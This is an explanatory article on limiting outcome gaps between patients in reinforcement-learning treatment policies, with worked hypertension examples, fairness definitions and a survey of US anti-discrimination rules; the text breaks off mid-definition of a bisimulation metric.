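# Limits on outcome gaps between patients in reinforcement learning for treatment policies

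## What the constraint asks of a treatment policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a sequence of decisions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which decisions bring the most reward in the long run. Treating a chronic disease is a similar process, in which a doctor chooses a treatment, sees how the patient does, and chooses again, sometimes for decades. Researchers have therefore used reinforcement learning to compute treatment policies, which are rules that map a patient's current state to a treatment.

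Researchers usually judge a treatment policy by the average health benefit it brings, but under a policy with a good average, some patients may still end up far worse off than others who seemed similar at the start. One proposed safeguard keeps the average as the goal but limits the difference in expected benefit between two patients, or two groups of patients, to a stated amount. The phrase "within-group return difference constraints", for limits that apply among similar patients, comes from April 2026 work on boosted distributional reinforcement learning, a method that pulls each patient's estimated outcomes towards those of the best-off patient in the same risk group. In both that work and the earlier studies of blood-pressure treatment on which it builds, the researchers simulated patients' futures and did not treat anyone.

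### A simulated patient with high blood pressure

High blood pressure, or hypertension, raises the risk of heart attack and stroke, and drugs can treat it. Researchers have simulated this treatment in several closely related models, including one by Garcia, Steimle and colleagues in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning* (2024). They took 4,590 records of adults aged 40 to 60 from a US health survey, representing 66.5 million people, and modelled what would happen to each person under different prescriptions.

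The model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of repeated decisions under uncertainty. At the start of each year, the doctor observes the patient's state, which consists of age, sex, race, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and one of ten health conditions. The health condition indicates whether the patient has had a heart attack or stroke, this year or earlier, or has died, and the cause of death.

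The doctor then picks an action. Garcia and colleagues distinguished five types of drug and arrived at 196 possible combinations. Marrero and Yi, in *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension* (2024), cut these to 21, reasoning that the benefit depends on how far blood pressure falls and very little on which drug lowers it. In their version, the doctor can prescribe zero to five drugs, each at half or standard dose. There is one way to prescribe no drugs, two ways to prescribe one, three ways to prescribe two, and so on up to six ways to prescribe five, for a total of 21.

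The patient then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that the modellers derived from published risk equations, drug trials and mortality tables. Drugs reduce the risk of an event, while a history of coronary heart disease triples the odds of another coronary event. In a Markov model, the probabilities for next year depend only on this year's state and treatment, so the state has to include the patient's history.

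Finally, the reward for the year is the patient's quality of life minus a small burden for each drug. In Garcia and colleagues' version, a healthy year counts as 1 and death as 0, with years after a heart attack or stroke in between, and each drug at standard dose subtracts about 0.002. A healthy year on three such drugs counts as about 0.994. Even this small burden can outweigh the benefit for a patient the drugs would hardly help.

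Solving the model means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, and the result can surprise doctors. Marrero and Yi found that for a 45-year-old non-smoker with mildly raised blood pressure, normal cholesterol and no diabetes, the optimal policy prescribes at most two drugs while the patient is healthy and stops treatment after a stroke. They suggest this is because the policy maximises quality-adjusted life rather than minimising the number of heart attacks and strokes. Similarly, if the objective does not include evenness of outcomes between patients, the optimisation does not favour it.

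### From yearly rewards to a return

The reward is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, defines one QALY as a year of life in perfect health. A 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes a hypothetical patient who would live three more years untreated at a quality of life of 0.61, for a total of 1.83 QALYs. With treatment, she would live five years at 0.97, for a total of 4.85. The gain of 3.02 QALYs comes from both better quality of life and longer survival.

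Add up one patient's yearly rewards and the total is that patient's return. Most of these models discount, meaning that they count later years for less. With a yearly discount factor γ and a reward r_t in year t, the return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Garcia and colleagues set γ to 0.97, as did Marrero and Yi later. A healthy year ten years from now then counts as 0.74 of a QALY, and one thirty years from now counts as 0.40.

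In *Fair Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, a forerunner of the boosted method from 2025, Chen and Marrero instead stopped counting after ten years and set γ to 1, so every year counts in full and the highest possible return is 10. They also left out the lump sum that Garcia and colleagues' model adds for life expected after year ten, to keep differences in later life expectancy out of the comparison. These choices change the size of any gap. One QALY is a tenth of the maximum over ten undiscounted years, but only about 3% of the maximum over an unlimited horizon at γ = 0.97, which is 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33.

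A return is also uncertain. Under some policy, a patient might have a 90% chance of staying well for ten years and gaining 9.9 QALYs, and a 10% chance of dying early with 4. These outcomes and their probabilities are the patient's return distribution. Its average, 9.31 in this example, is the expected return, written J. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only J, while distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution.

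This spread describes how much one patient's return can vary by chance. It is easily confused with the return gap, which is the difference between the expected returns of two patients or groups and would remain even if everyone's luck averaged out.

Any flaw in the unit used to measure outcomes also affects the gap. POST reports the criticism that QALYs can disadvantage older and disabled people, and notes that weighting every QALY equally can disadvantage patients who start from poorer health. Two patients with equal returns therefore show no gap by this measure, but they have not necessarily been treated fairly.

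### The same average, very different gaps

The usual objective is to maximise J for a single patient, or the average J for a population, but averaging creates a problem. The table shows three policies for four invented patients, with undiscounted expected returns in QALYs over ten years.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 (low risk) | 9.6 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Patient 2 (low risk) | 7.8 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
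| Patient 3 (high risk) | 7.4 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| Patient 4 (high risk) | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| **Average of all four** | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Gap within the low-risk group | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Gap within the high-risk group | 2.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Gap between the group averages | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

An algorithm that maximises the average could choose any of the three policies. But under policy A, patient 2 can expect almost two QALYs fewer than patient 1, who is in the same risk group, while under policy B their expected QALYs are nearly equal.

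When Chen and Marrero simulated a policy trained without regard to fairness, the healthiest of their three groups averaged 9.74 QALYs out of a possible 10 and the least healthy averaged 5.11. Much of that difference may not come from the policy, since the least healthy group is older and already has hypertension. A return gap measures the whole difference in outcomes, including any part that no prescription could remove.

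### The constraint itself

In its basic form the constrained problem reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i(\pi_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_i(\pi_i) - J_j(\pi_j)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every compared pair } (i,j).$$

Here J_i is the expected return of patient or group i under the policy π_i that applies to them, N is the number of patients or groups, and ε is the tolerance, the largest difference allowed. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, apply this inequality to demographic groups and maximise the sum of their returns. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, pose nearly the same problem for two groups, but weight each group's return by its share of the population. They call the condition ε-return parity.

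The tolerance has the same unit as the return, so in the hypertension model ε = 0.5 allows a gap of up to half a QALY. At ε = 0 the returns must be identical. If yearly rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the horizon is ten undiscounted years, no gap can exceed 10, so ε = 10 imposes no constraint. Someone has to choose a value in between, because the mathematics does not determine it.

Within a group, it is enough to compare the best-off patient, who has the highest return, with the worst-off, who has the lowest. If their returns are within ε of each other, so are those of every other pair in the group.

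The inequality applies to results, so two patients need not receive the same drugs and may well have to receive different ones. In Song and colleagues' set-up, the groups have the same possible states, treatments and rewards, but they differ in their starting conditions and in how they respond to treatment, so identical treatment can produce unequal returns. Song and colleagues therefore allow each group its own policy.

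The inequality allows a gap to close by raising the lower return, lowering the higher one, or both. Going from policy A to policy B raises patient 2's return by 0.9 QALYs and lowers patient 1's by 0.7, but a policy that only lowered patient 1's return could satisfy the same limit. The reason to raise the lower return comes from the objective, which is to maximise the average.

### Within groups or between them

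The requirements on a treatment policy depend on which pairs the constraint compares. A within-group constraint compares patients whom the modeller has grouped by clinical similarity. A between-group constraint compares the average returns of groups, such as men and women, or low-risk and high-risk patients.

A policy can pass either test and fail the other, as the table shows. With a tolerance of 0.5, policy B passes the within-group test but fails the between-group test by a wide margin, and its gap between group averages is slightly larger than policy A's. Policy C passes the between-group test because both groups average 7.5, but it fails the within-group test because one low-risk patient gets four QALYs fewer than the other. If the constraint covered every pair among the four patients, all three policies would fail.

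*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) makes the usual distinction in fair machine learning between individual fairness, which means treating individuals similarly, and group fairness, which means that outcomes have a similar distribution across groups. The between-group constraint is a form of group fairness, and Song and colleagues identify it with demographic parity, the requirement that outcomes not depend on group membership. The within-group constraint has features of both. It compares individuals, as individual fairness does, but it compares their outcomes rather than how the doctor treats them.

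Chen and Marrero's 2025 study uses a between-group constraint. They grouped patients by their chance of avoiding heart attacks and strokes rather than by race or sex, but the healthiest group was mostly younger white women and the least healthy had a high proportion of Black men. A constraint between risk groups can therefore also affect racial gaps, whereas one within risk groups would leave most of that difference in place because it only compares patients in the same group.

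### A limit or a price

Researchers can impose the constraint in two ways. A hard constraint rules out every policy whose gap exceeds ε, however good its average. A penalty rules out nothing, and instead subtracts from a policy's score an amount proportional to the gap:

$$\text{score} = \text{average return} - \lambda \times \text{gap}.$$

The penalty weight λ sets how much average outcome is worth giving up to narrow the gap. Suppose that policy B's evenness lowered its average from 7.5 to 7.3 QALYs, and take the larger of the two within-group gaps as the measure, which is 2.2 for policy A and 0.2 for policy B. At λ = 0.05, policy A scores higher, with 7.39 against 7.29. At λ = 0.2, policy B scores higher, with 7.26 against 7.06. The two policies tie at λ = 0.1, where closing two QALYs of gap is worth giving up 0.2 of a QALY on average.

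Song and colleagues use a hard limit, while Chen and Marrero use a penalty and measure the remaining gap after training. With a penalty, choosing λ does not by itself guarantee that the final gap will fall below a given number. But a penalty is easier to add to an existing learning algorithm, and it always leaves some policy to choose, whereas a hard limit may be impossible to meet.

### How this differs from a cap on harm

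Earlier work in this field already sets limits on single decisions for single patients. Garcia and colleagues, for example, don't let their policies prescribe treatment when the upper blood-pressure reading is below 120 or the lower one is below 55, and they require some treatment above 150/90.

Constrained reinforcement learning usually caps a running total. The modeller defines a separate cost C, such as the number of adverse events, and admits only policies π whose expected total cost J_C(π) is at most a threshold θ. One example is a cap on the expected number of strokes, which a doctor could check for each patient without knowing how anyone else was doing.

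A limit on the return gap has no such separate cost. It restricts the difference between two patients' returns, and those returns are what the policy is supposed to maximise. Whether a policy is acceptable for patient 1 therefore depends on how patient 2 fares. The limit can still be written in the older form by treating the two patients as one joint process whose yearly "cost" is the first patient's reward minus the second's. Song and colleagues note that earlier research on long-term fairness borrowed techniques from safe reinforcement learning, where caps on a cost are standard.

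But the two kinds of limit behave differently when one patient's outcome improves. If a new drug raised patient 1 from 8.9 to 9.4 QALYs under policy B and left patient 2 at 8.7, nobody would be worse off, and the drug need not breach any cap on strokes or side effects. The constraint would still forbid the change, because the gap would now be 0.7, above the tolerance of 0.5.

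## Why gaps in outcome are treated as a matter of equity or safety

A limit on the return gap can forbid an improvement for one patient because another patient hasn't improved, so it needs a good reason. Researchers defend these limits on grounds of fairness between patients with the same illness, fairness between social groups, or safety. These arguments have different weaknesses, and they don't all support the same constraint.

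### Patients with the same clinical need

The argument from like cases is that patients with the same clinical need should have similar prospects. Chen and Marrero (2026) designed their method around this idea in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They modelled about 16.7 million Americans aged 50 to 54 who had never had a heart attack or stroke. They sorted them into groups at low, intermediate and high risk of cardiovascular disease, and limited differences in outcome only within each group. In their view, it may not be clinically or ethically desirable to hold a 45-year-old with mild hypertension and an 80-year-old with several illnesses to the same standard.

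In their simulation, the researchers trained a distributional algorithm without any constraint. Among high-risk patients, the best-off could then expect 19.78 discounted QALYs, the median patient 18.64 and the worst-off 17.06. The best-off and worst-off patients differed by 2.72 QALYs, even though the researchers regarded them as comparable.

Whether this gap is unfair depends on how well the worst-off patient could have done. Each simulated patient has their own probabilities of illness, so two members of a group may respond differently to the same drugs. If 17.06 was the highest return any treatment could achieve for that patient, the gap reflects the patient's health, and a doctor could close it only by harming someone else. If a better treatment plan existed, the algorithm was at fault. The constrained method raised the lowest return in the group to 19.37, which suggests that most of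 the gap was avoidable.

Fairness between similar patients seems to require a limit on each patient's shortfall from their own best possible return. The gap to the best-off patient reasonably approximates that shortfall only if everyone in the group could reach roughly the same result. Chen and Marrero group patients with this in mind, but with three groups for 16.7 million people, patients in the same group may still differ meaningfully. The choice of groups also partly determines what counts as unfair.

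Chen and Marrero also warn that a learning algorithm may make some patients worse off to improve the average. This can happen only if patients share a policy or need the same scarce treatment. Otherwise, treating one patient well takes nothing from another, and the average return is highest when each patient's own return is highest. A perfect optimiser would then already give everyone the best available care, and a limit on the gap could only make somebody worse off.

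A policy can sacrifice some patients' outcomes for others' when it has to serve everyone, when patients compete for a limited supply of treatment, or when one neural network has too little data to fit all of them. The hypertension model does not limit the supply of drugs, so the gains for its worst-off patients seem to come from correcting imperfect learning rather than from transferring treatment away from patients who had been getting too much. These gains are still worth having, but they are a weaker argument for equality than they first appear.

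### Bias in medical records

Fairness between social groups is a separate concern because a policy may learn from medical records that reflect unequal care. If doctors rarely offered an effective treatment to one group, the records contain few examples of these patients benefiting from it, so an algorithm has little evidence for recommending it to that group.

Measurements may also mislead. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. A policy that allocates help according to reported pain would give Hispanic patients too little, even if ethnicity were not one of its inputs.

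Researchers can look for unequal care before they train a model to recommend treatments. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) describes a method for doing this in sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It reconstructs doctors' treatment policies from intensive-care records, then tests whether the doctors' choices would have differed if the patient's gender, race or insurance had been different.

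Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence that learned policies can favour certain groups. They trained new policies on data from 207 patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week for 12 weeks, an automated system had assigned every patient a recorded call of under five minutes, a longer recorded call, or 20 minutes with a human counsellor, whose time was scarce. When a new policy's inputs included education, age, sex or ethnicity, it tended to give more treatment to patients who were more educated, younger, male or non-Hispanic.

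That result concerns who gets treatment, though, and a return gap concerns how patients fare afterwards. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) comes closer, with estimates of a learned policy's value for each group. The values are negative, and those nearer zero are better:

| Group | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|
| Black | −0.150 |
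| White | −0.177 |
| Asian | −0.199 |
| Hispanic | −0.206 |
| Other race | −0.218 |
| Women | −0.184 |
| Men (including sex unknown) | −0.195 |

The estimates hardly differed between age groups below 65, but the uncertainty intervals for Black, White and "other" patients don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the racial gaps. Black patients have the best estimate, which a simple account based on biased records would not predict. This doesn't show that the policy favours them, because a group's value depends on both its health before treatment and the policy. Separating the two requires a comparison with the care each group would otherwise have received.

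In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) studied 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Their policy chose between nine options, such as help with housing, support for substance use, or waiting. They then used a model to estimate how patients would have fared under the learned policy and under usual care.

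Under the learned policy, 46% of patients needed emergency or hospital care, compared with 58% under usual care. The policy also narrowed the measured disparities, from 8.9% to 5.6% by race and ethnicity and from 5.3% to 3.8% by gender. The disparity by race and ethnicity was still above the 5% that the researchers had set as acceptable.

These numbers should be treated with some caution. Basu and colleagues, who all work for the company Waymark, describe them in the abstract as disparities in acute event rates. But their methods section defines the measure as the largest difference between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates. These rates measure how accurate predictions are, so a policy could do well on this measure and still leave one group in hospital far more often. Some groups are also very small. Only 33 of the 3,175 patients were Asian, so a test set of 318 would contain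 about three of them.

Another Medicaid study, *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025), found no clear racial gap. The estimated values for racial groups overlapped, although the method was designed with fairness in mind.

A learned policy can treat groups differently, and studies have found outcome gaps between groups. But none of these studies shows that a learned policy widened an outcome gap compared with existing care, and in the one direct comparison the gaps shrank. This evidence is a better reason to measure gaps between groups than to assume in advance which group a policy will harm.

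### Consistency as a kind of safety

Chen and Marrero also argue from safety. They say that in many high-stakes settings the main concern is the consistency of the outcomes themselves rather than any separate cost, because outcomes may be good on average but unacceptable for a particular patient.

A limit on gaps in return adds to a cap on adverse events because the return reflects lost years of life whatever the cause. A patient can stay below a cap on strokes while losing years to heart attacks.

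Comparing similar patients also avoids the need for a single minimum standard. Suppose a modeller required at least 25 discounted QALYs for every patient. In Chen and Marrero's simulation, the best-off high-risk patient gets 19.78, so no one in that group would meet the requirement. The best-off low-risk patient gets 32.35, so a similar patient with 25 would do very badly by comparison but still meet it.

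The trouble is that a small gap is compatible with everyone doing badly, and Chen and Marrero's own experiments contain a striking case. They tried replacing their measure of the difference between two patients' return distributions with another one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and gave it a heavy penalty weight of 0.5. These were the results for the high-risk group, in discounted QALYs:

| Training method | Best-off | Median | Worst-off | Gap |
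|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.78 | 18.64 | 17.06 | 2.72 |
| Chen and Marrero's main method | 19.78 | 19.63 | 19.37 | 0.41 |
| Kullback–Leibler, heavy penalty | 13.62 | 13.53 | 13.37 | 0.25 |

Judged by the gap alone, the last policy is the best of the three, and it would be the only one to meet a tolerance of 0.3. But it gives each of these patients about six fewer QALYs than the main method, and its best-off patient does worse than the worst-off patient under no constraint. Chen and Marrero attribute the poor results to the unstable learning signal this divergence produces, and they don't recommend it. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* reports a similar problem in predictions for people treated for opioid addiction, where one correction method often narrowed the gaps by increasing every group's error rates.

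Consistency between patients doesn't make any one patient's future more certain. Two patients with identical return distributions, each with a 10% chance of an early death, have no gap between them, but their doctor might still find that risk unacceptable. Chen and Marrero introduce their argument with the danger of "high-risk, high-reward" strategies, but their constraint would detect only a difference in risk between similar patients, not a risk they share equally.

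What the safety argument really supports is a floor under each patient's return:

$$J_i \ge J_{\text{ref}} - \varepsilon.$$

Here J_ref is a good result for a similar patient, which the modeller fixes in advance. Because it is fixed, nobody can meet the requirement by making the best-off patient worse off. Chen and Marrero partly follow this approach, taking their reference from an earlier round of training without any penalty. A gap measured between patients after training lacks this protection, because the best-off patient's return may have fallen too.

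### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

All of these arguments concern how patients fare. A good deal of work on fairness asks instead whether a policy makes the same decisions for different people. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, separate the two demands. Let x be what the decision-maker knows about a person apart from a sensitive attribute such as sex, and let s and s′ be two values of that attribute. A policy π has action fairness if

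$$\pi(a \mid s, x) = \pi(a \mid s', x) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

which means that two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute have the same chance of each treatment. It has outcome fairness if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R \mid s, x] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R \mid s', x],$$

which means that they can expect the same result R. This comparison is narrower than a between-group constraint and closer in spirit to a within-group one, because it compares people with the same clinical record.

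Equal treatment often produces unequal outcomes. Bian and colleagues give the example of a job-training scheme that admits everyone on equal terms but benefits some participants less because they lack transport or have children to look after. In the real training data they analysed, one demographic group had a nearly 20% lower probability of getting an internship than another.

In medicine, outcomes often differ between groups that receive similar treatment. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) covers 44,974 stroke patients. In every combination of sex and age group, doctors sent between 87% and 92% of patients home with a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but disability three months later rose steadily with age in both sexes. Few people would call that difference unfair, since older patients recover less well from a stroke for many reasons besides their prescriptions. This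 is a problem for any constraint that counts the whole difference in outcome, because such a constraint also counts the part due to those other reasons.

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* examines two versions of a calculator, one that used race and one that did not. The calculator estimates young children's risk of urinary infection to help doctors decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter. Switching to the version without race changed the advice from "don't sample" to "sample" for 27 of 112 Black children, and from "sample" to "don't sample" for 7. Among the 180 other children, the advice changed to "sample" for 8 and to "don't sample" for 35.

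Despite these large shifts, the children's expected outcomes and the outcome gap between the groups stayed almost the same. The original calculator had treated Black children differently without a detectable effect on their outcomes, although with only 292 children, a modest effect could have been missed. Anyone who looked only at outcomes would not have seen the unequal treatment.

The two demands can also conflict outright. Suppose that men and women with identical records can receive standard or intensive treatment, with these invented returns in QALYs:

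| | Standard | Intensive |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Women | 7.0 | 8.5 |

Giving everyone intensive treatment is best for both sexes and treats them alike, but it leaves a gap of 0.5. To close the gap, the policy would have to put half of the men on standard treatment, which would lower the men's average to 8.5 without helping any women. No policy here can both treat the sexes alike and close the gap, because men do better than women on either treatment, and therefore on any mix of the two that is the same for both sexes.

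Now suppose women could expect 9.4 QALYs on intensive treatment. If the policy gives intensive treatment to about 71% of each sex, chosen at random, men and women can both expect 8.7. This policy is fair in both senses, and it is possible because women now do better than men on one treatment and worse on the other. Bian and colleagues include a requirement of this kind among their conditions for a doubly fair policy. But the policy is absurd as medicine, because both sexes would do better if everyone received intensive treatment, with men expecting 9.0 and women 9.4.

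Bian and colleagues recognise that fairness in actions, fairness in outcomes and a high average return usually conflict. They look for policies where neither kind of fairness can improve without a loss in the other, and among these they favour policies with a high average return. Someone still has to decide how much of each goal to accept.

### Decisions that do not depend on race or sex

Counterfactual fairness is a stricter version of the demand for equal decisions. It requires that a patient would have had the same chance of each treatment if they had belonged to another group, with everything that follows from membership changed as well. For a single decision, Wang and colleagues write the condition as

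$$P^{\pi}\big(A^{Z \leftarrow z'}(u) = a\big) = P^{\pi}\big(A^{Z \leftarrow z}(u) = a\big).$$

Z is the sensitive attribute, z is the patient's actual group, and z′ is any other group. u represents everything about the patient that group membership did not cause, and A with the superscript Z ← z′ is the treatment the patient would have received as a member of group z′.

Checking the condition requires a model of cause and effect. For a Hispanic patient who reports a pain score of 4, the modeller infers the underlying pain from the report, changes the patient's ethnicity in the model, and recalculates the report. If Hispanic patients report one point less than others with the same underlying pain, the recalculated score is 5. A policy that offers a counsellor to everyone at 5 or above would then fail the condition, even though it never uses ethnicity, because the imagined patient would be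 offered a counsellor and the real one would not.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a training method. They estimate the state that each patient would have had in each group, assuming that unexplained differences between patients simply add to their scores, and then run an ordinary learning algorithm on the reconstructed data. They applied it to the opioid patients, with one sensitive attribute at a time. In these results an unfairness score of 0 means that changing the attribute would not change the treatment, and value is the estimated total reward:

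| Policy | Unfairness (sex) | Value (sex) | Unfairness (ethnicity) | Value (ethnicity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 0.61 | 57.20 | 0.39 | 56.87 |
| Leaves it out | 0.08 | 56.96 | 0.21 | 57.00 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.07 | 56.95 | 0.16 | 56.93 |
| Chooses at random | 0.00 | 56.53 | 0.00 | 56.54 |

Leaving the attribute out removed most of the unfairness for sex and nearly half of it for ethnicity, and the causal method removed a little more. Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that fairness came without a significant loss of benefit. This was partly because the choice of policy made so little difference to the reward. Even choosing treatments at random lowered it by only 0.3 to 0.7 points out of 57, and most of the estimates are uncertain by 0.3 points or more.

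Counterfactual fairness doesn't limit the return gap. A policy could satisfy it while women fared far worse than men, if the available treatments worked less well for women. Wang and colleagues also hold a patient's earlier treatments fixed, because nobody can undo them, so under their definition, years of neglect by doctors don't entitle a patient to extra care. A return gap would include the lasting effects of that neglect.

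A policy that equalises returns may still break counterfactual fairness. Song and colleagues allow a separate policy for each group, so two patients with identical records could receive different drugs because one is a man and the other a woman. Someone who thinks that sex or race should never decide a prescription will object to this, even if the groups' outcomes are equal.

### What US anti-discrimination rules require

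The closest US law to this subject is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010), which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The current rule under it (Federal Register, 2024) has a provision, § 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools". According to *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, a summary by the consultancy The Salus Group, the rule covers AI and clinical algorithms and requires organisations that use them to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination.

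A treatment policy used to advise doctors would plausibly fall under this provision. But the duty to look for discrimination and reduce it doesn't set a maximum return gap, and a hospital could try to meet that duty without ever calculating a return.

On 22 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in the official notice, and the rest of the rule remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). The US health department (HHS, 2026) also described the core protections as still in effect in its 1 June announcement.

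A second change concerned outcomes more directly. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The health department's regulations under Title VI used to cover "disparate impact", meaning conduct that has a discriminatory effect even if nobody intended one. Of the ideas in these rules, disparate impact is the closest to a between-group constraint. On 23 July 2026, HHS (2026) announced a final rule ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the rule took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

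Title VI now prohibits only intentional discrimination. A hospital that gave each race its own treatment policy to equalise returns could therefore face a harder legal question than one that used a single policy and tolerated the gap.

Neither set of rules helps patients much if they differ only in how well a policy serves them. Two white men of the same age and risk group, both without disabilities, might have outcomes that differ by 2.7 QALYs. No protected characteristic would distinguish them, so a hospital that limited the gap between them would be doing so by choice.

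## Which patients are compared, and how the difference is measured

A hospital that decides to limit gaps in patient outcomes must also specify which patients are comparable, whose benefit counts toward the return, and how to express the difference between two uncertain outcomes as a single number.

### Groups by sex, race or clinical risk

The easiest groups to form are those already in the medical record, such as men and women, or Black and white patients. They match the categories of anti-discrimination law, and an outsider can check them. Like much of the work in this area, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* assumes that the algorithm has access to each person's group and that nobody changes group during training.

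These groups are large and mixed, though, so outcomes can differ widely within a group even when the group averages are equal, as under policy C in the table of four invented patients. Equal averages by sex and by race also don't guarantee that Black women do as well as other patients, so some researchers have built methods for many overlapping groups.

Patients can instead be grouped by health. Chen and Marrero's 2025 algorithm accepts sex or race groups if the modeller supplies them, but in their case study they grouped patients by risk. For each possible treatment, they ranked the patients by their chance of avoiding heart attacks and strokes, and averaged each patient's ranks over all the treatments. They used k-means clustering to group patients by these averages. This method places k centres among the data, assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average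 of its patients, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

With k = 3, this produced a healthy group, a sick group and a middle group of mostly middle-aged patients, with a mix of Black women and white men. But ranks don't show how large the differences between patients are. If the rankings agree across treatments, the average ranks are evenly spaced, and k-means cuts the list into thirds. A patient just above a cut may have almost the same risk as the patient just below it.

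Chen and Marrero built one composite patient for the healthiest group and another for the sickest, each by averaging models of patients from the top and bottom of that group's ranking. During training, their penalty compares only these two composites, so the middle group doesn't affect it.

The measure they used after training, the average gap between each pair of the three group means, has a similar limitation in that it is unaffected by where the middle mean lies between the other two. If the lowest mean is a below the middle one and the highest is b above it, the three gaps are a, b and a + b, so their average is always two-thirds of the largest. Under the unconstrained policy, the highest and lowest means are 9.74 and 5.11 QALYs, a difference of 4.63, so the measure is 3.09.

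In 2026, Chen and Marrero clustered patients by their features, including demographic information, blood pressure and diabetes, rather than by ranked risk. They again chose k = 3, this time by the elbow method, which involves trying several values of k, adding up the squared distances from patients to their group's centre, and stopping when another group would reduce the total only slightly. This summarises the data compactly, but it doesn't test whether everyone in a group could achieve similar health.

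Clustering on features also depends on their units. Unless the modeller rescales the features, a difference of 20 points in blood pressure adds 400 to the squared distance between two patients, while a difference in diabetes status, coded as 0 or 1, adds only 1. Two patients could then share a group because their blood pressure is similar, even though one has diabetes and the other doesn't.

### What a limit within risk groups leaves alone

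A limit on outcome gaps within risk groups does not restrict the differences between groups, which can be large. In Chen and Marrero's 2026 simulation, the gap in expected QALYs between the median low-risk patient and the median high-risk patient was 12.98 without the limit and 12.56 with it.

If race is unevenly spread across the risk groups, a racial gap can remain even when every within-group gap is zero. Suppose that 80% of white patients and 20% of Black patients are in the low-risk group, and the rest are in the high-risk group. Every low-risk patient can expect 32 QALYs and every high-risk patient 20. These numbers are invented, but the returns are about as large as those in the simulation. White patients then average 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 20 = 29.6 QALYs and Black patients average 22.4, a gap of 7.2 QALYs.

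More generally, let w_k and b_k be the shares of white and Black patients who are in risk group k, and let W_k and B_k be their average returns in that group. The racial gap is

$$\bar W - \bar B = \sum_k (w_k - b_k)\,B_k + \sum_k w_k\,(W_k - B_k).$$

The constraint compares white and Black patients in the same risk group, so it limits the last sum to ε. This is useful because it rules out a policy that serves Black patients worse than equally sick white patients. But the constraint does not limit the other sum, which depends on who is in which risk group. In the 2025 study, where race and risk were strongly correlated, that sum could have made up most of the racial gap.

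Whether this is a fault depends on why the groups differ. No prescription can remove a difference in age. But if Black men reached the high-risk group sooner because they had received worse care, grouping patients by current health takes the effects of that care as given.

If patients are clustered on demographic information that includes race, two otherwise similar patients of different races can end up in different groups, and the constraint then no longer compares them.

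### Coarse and fine groups

A within-group limit applies only to pairs of patients in the same group, so splitting patients into more groups weakens it. If 1,000 patients form a single group, the limit applies to all 499,500 pairs. Splitting them into 100 groups of ten leaves only 4,500 pairs, less than 1% of the original number. If each patient is a separate group, there are no pairs to compare and any policy satisfies the limit.

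Dividing patients into finer groups avoids comparing those who could never do equally well, but it can hide bad treatment shared by a whole group. For example, if a neural network has learned poor prescriptions for all ten patients of an unusual type, their returns may be almost identical, and even the best of those returns is a low standard for the other nine patients. Each group's average is also harder to estimate when the group is small.

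Splitting an existing group can only remove comparisons, so a policy that met the limit before the split still meets it afterwards. Rerunning k-means with a larger k, however, can move the boundaries and put patients from different groups into the same group, so a policy that passed with three groups may fail with four.

A sharp boundary between groups also separates some nearly identical patients. If two groups meet at a 15% risk of heart attack, a patient at 14.9% is compared with one at 8% but not with one at 15.1%. Chen and Marrero acknowledge that their results depend on the clustering method and the number of groups, and that adding other illnesses or social circumstances could change which patients are comparable. They suggest replacing the groups with weights that vary smoothly with similarity, so that differences between nearly identical patients count much more than differences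 between dissimilar ones.

### Similarity without groups

Smooth weights need a measure of similarity. Blood pressure and age are only indirect guides, because what matters is whether two patients would fare alike under the same treatments. A bisimulation metric measures this directly. For patients in states i and j, it is the function d that satisfies

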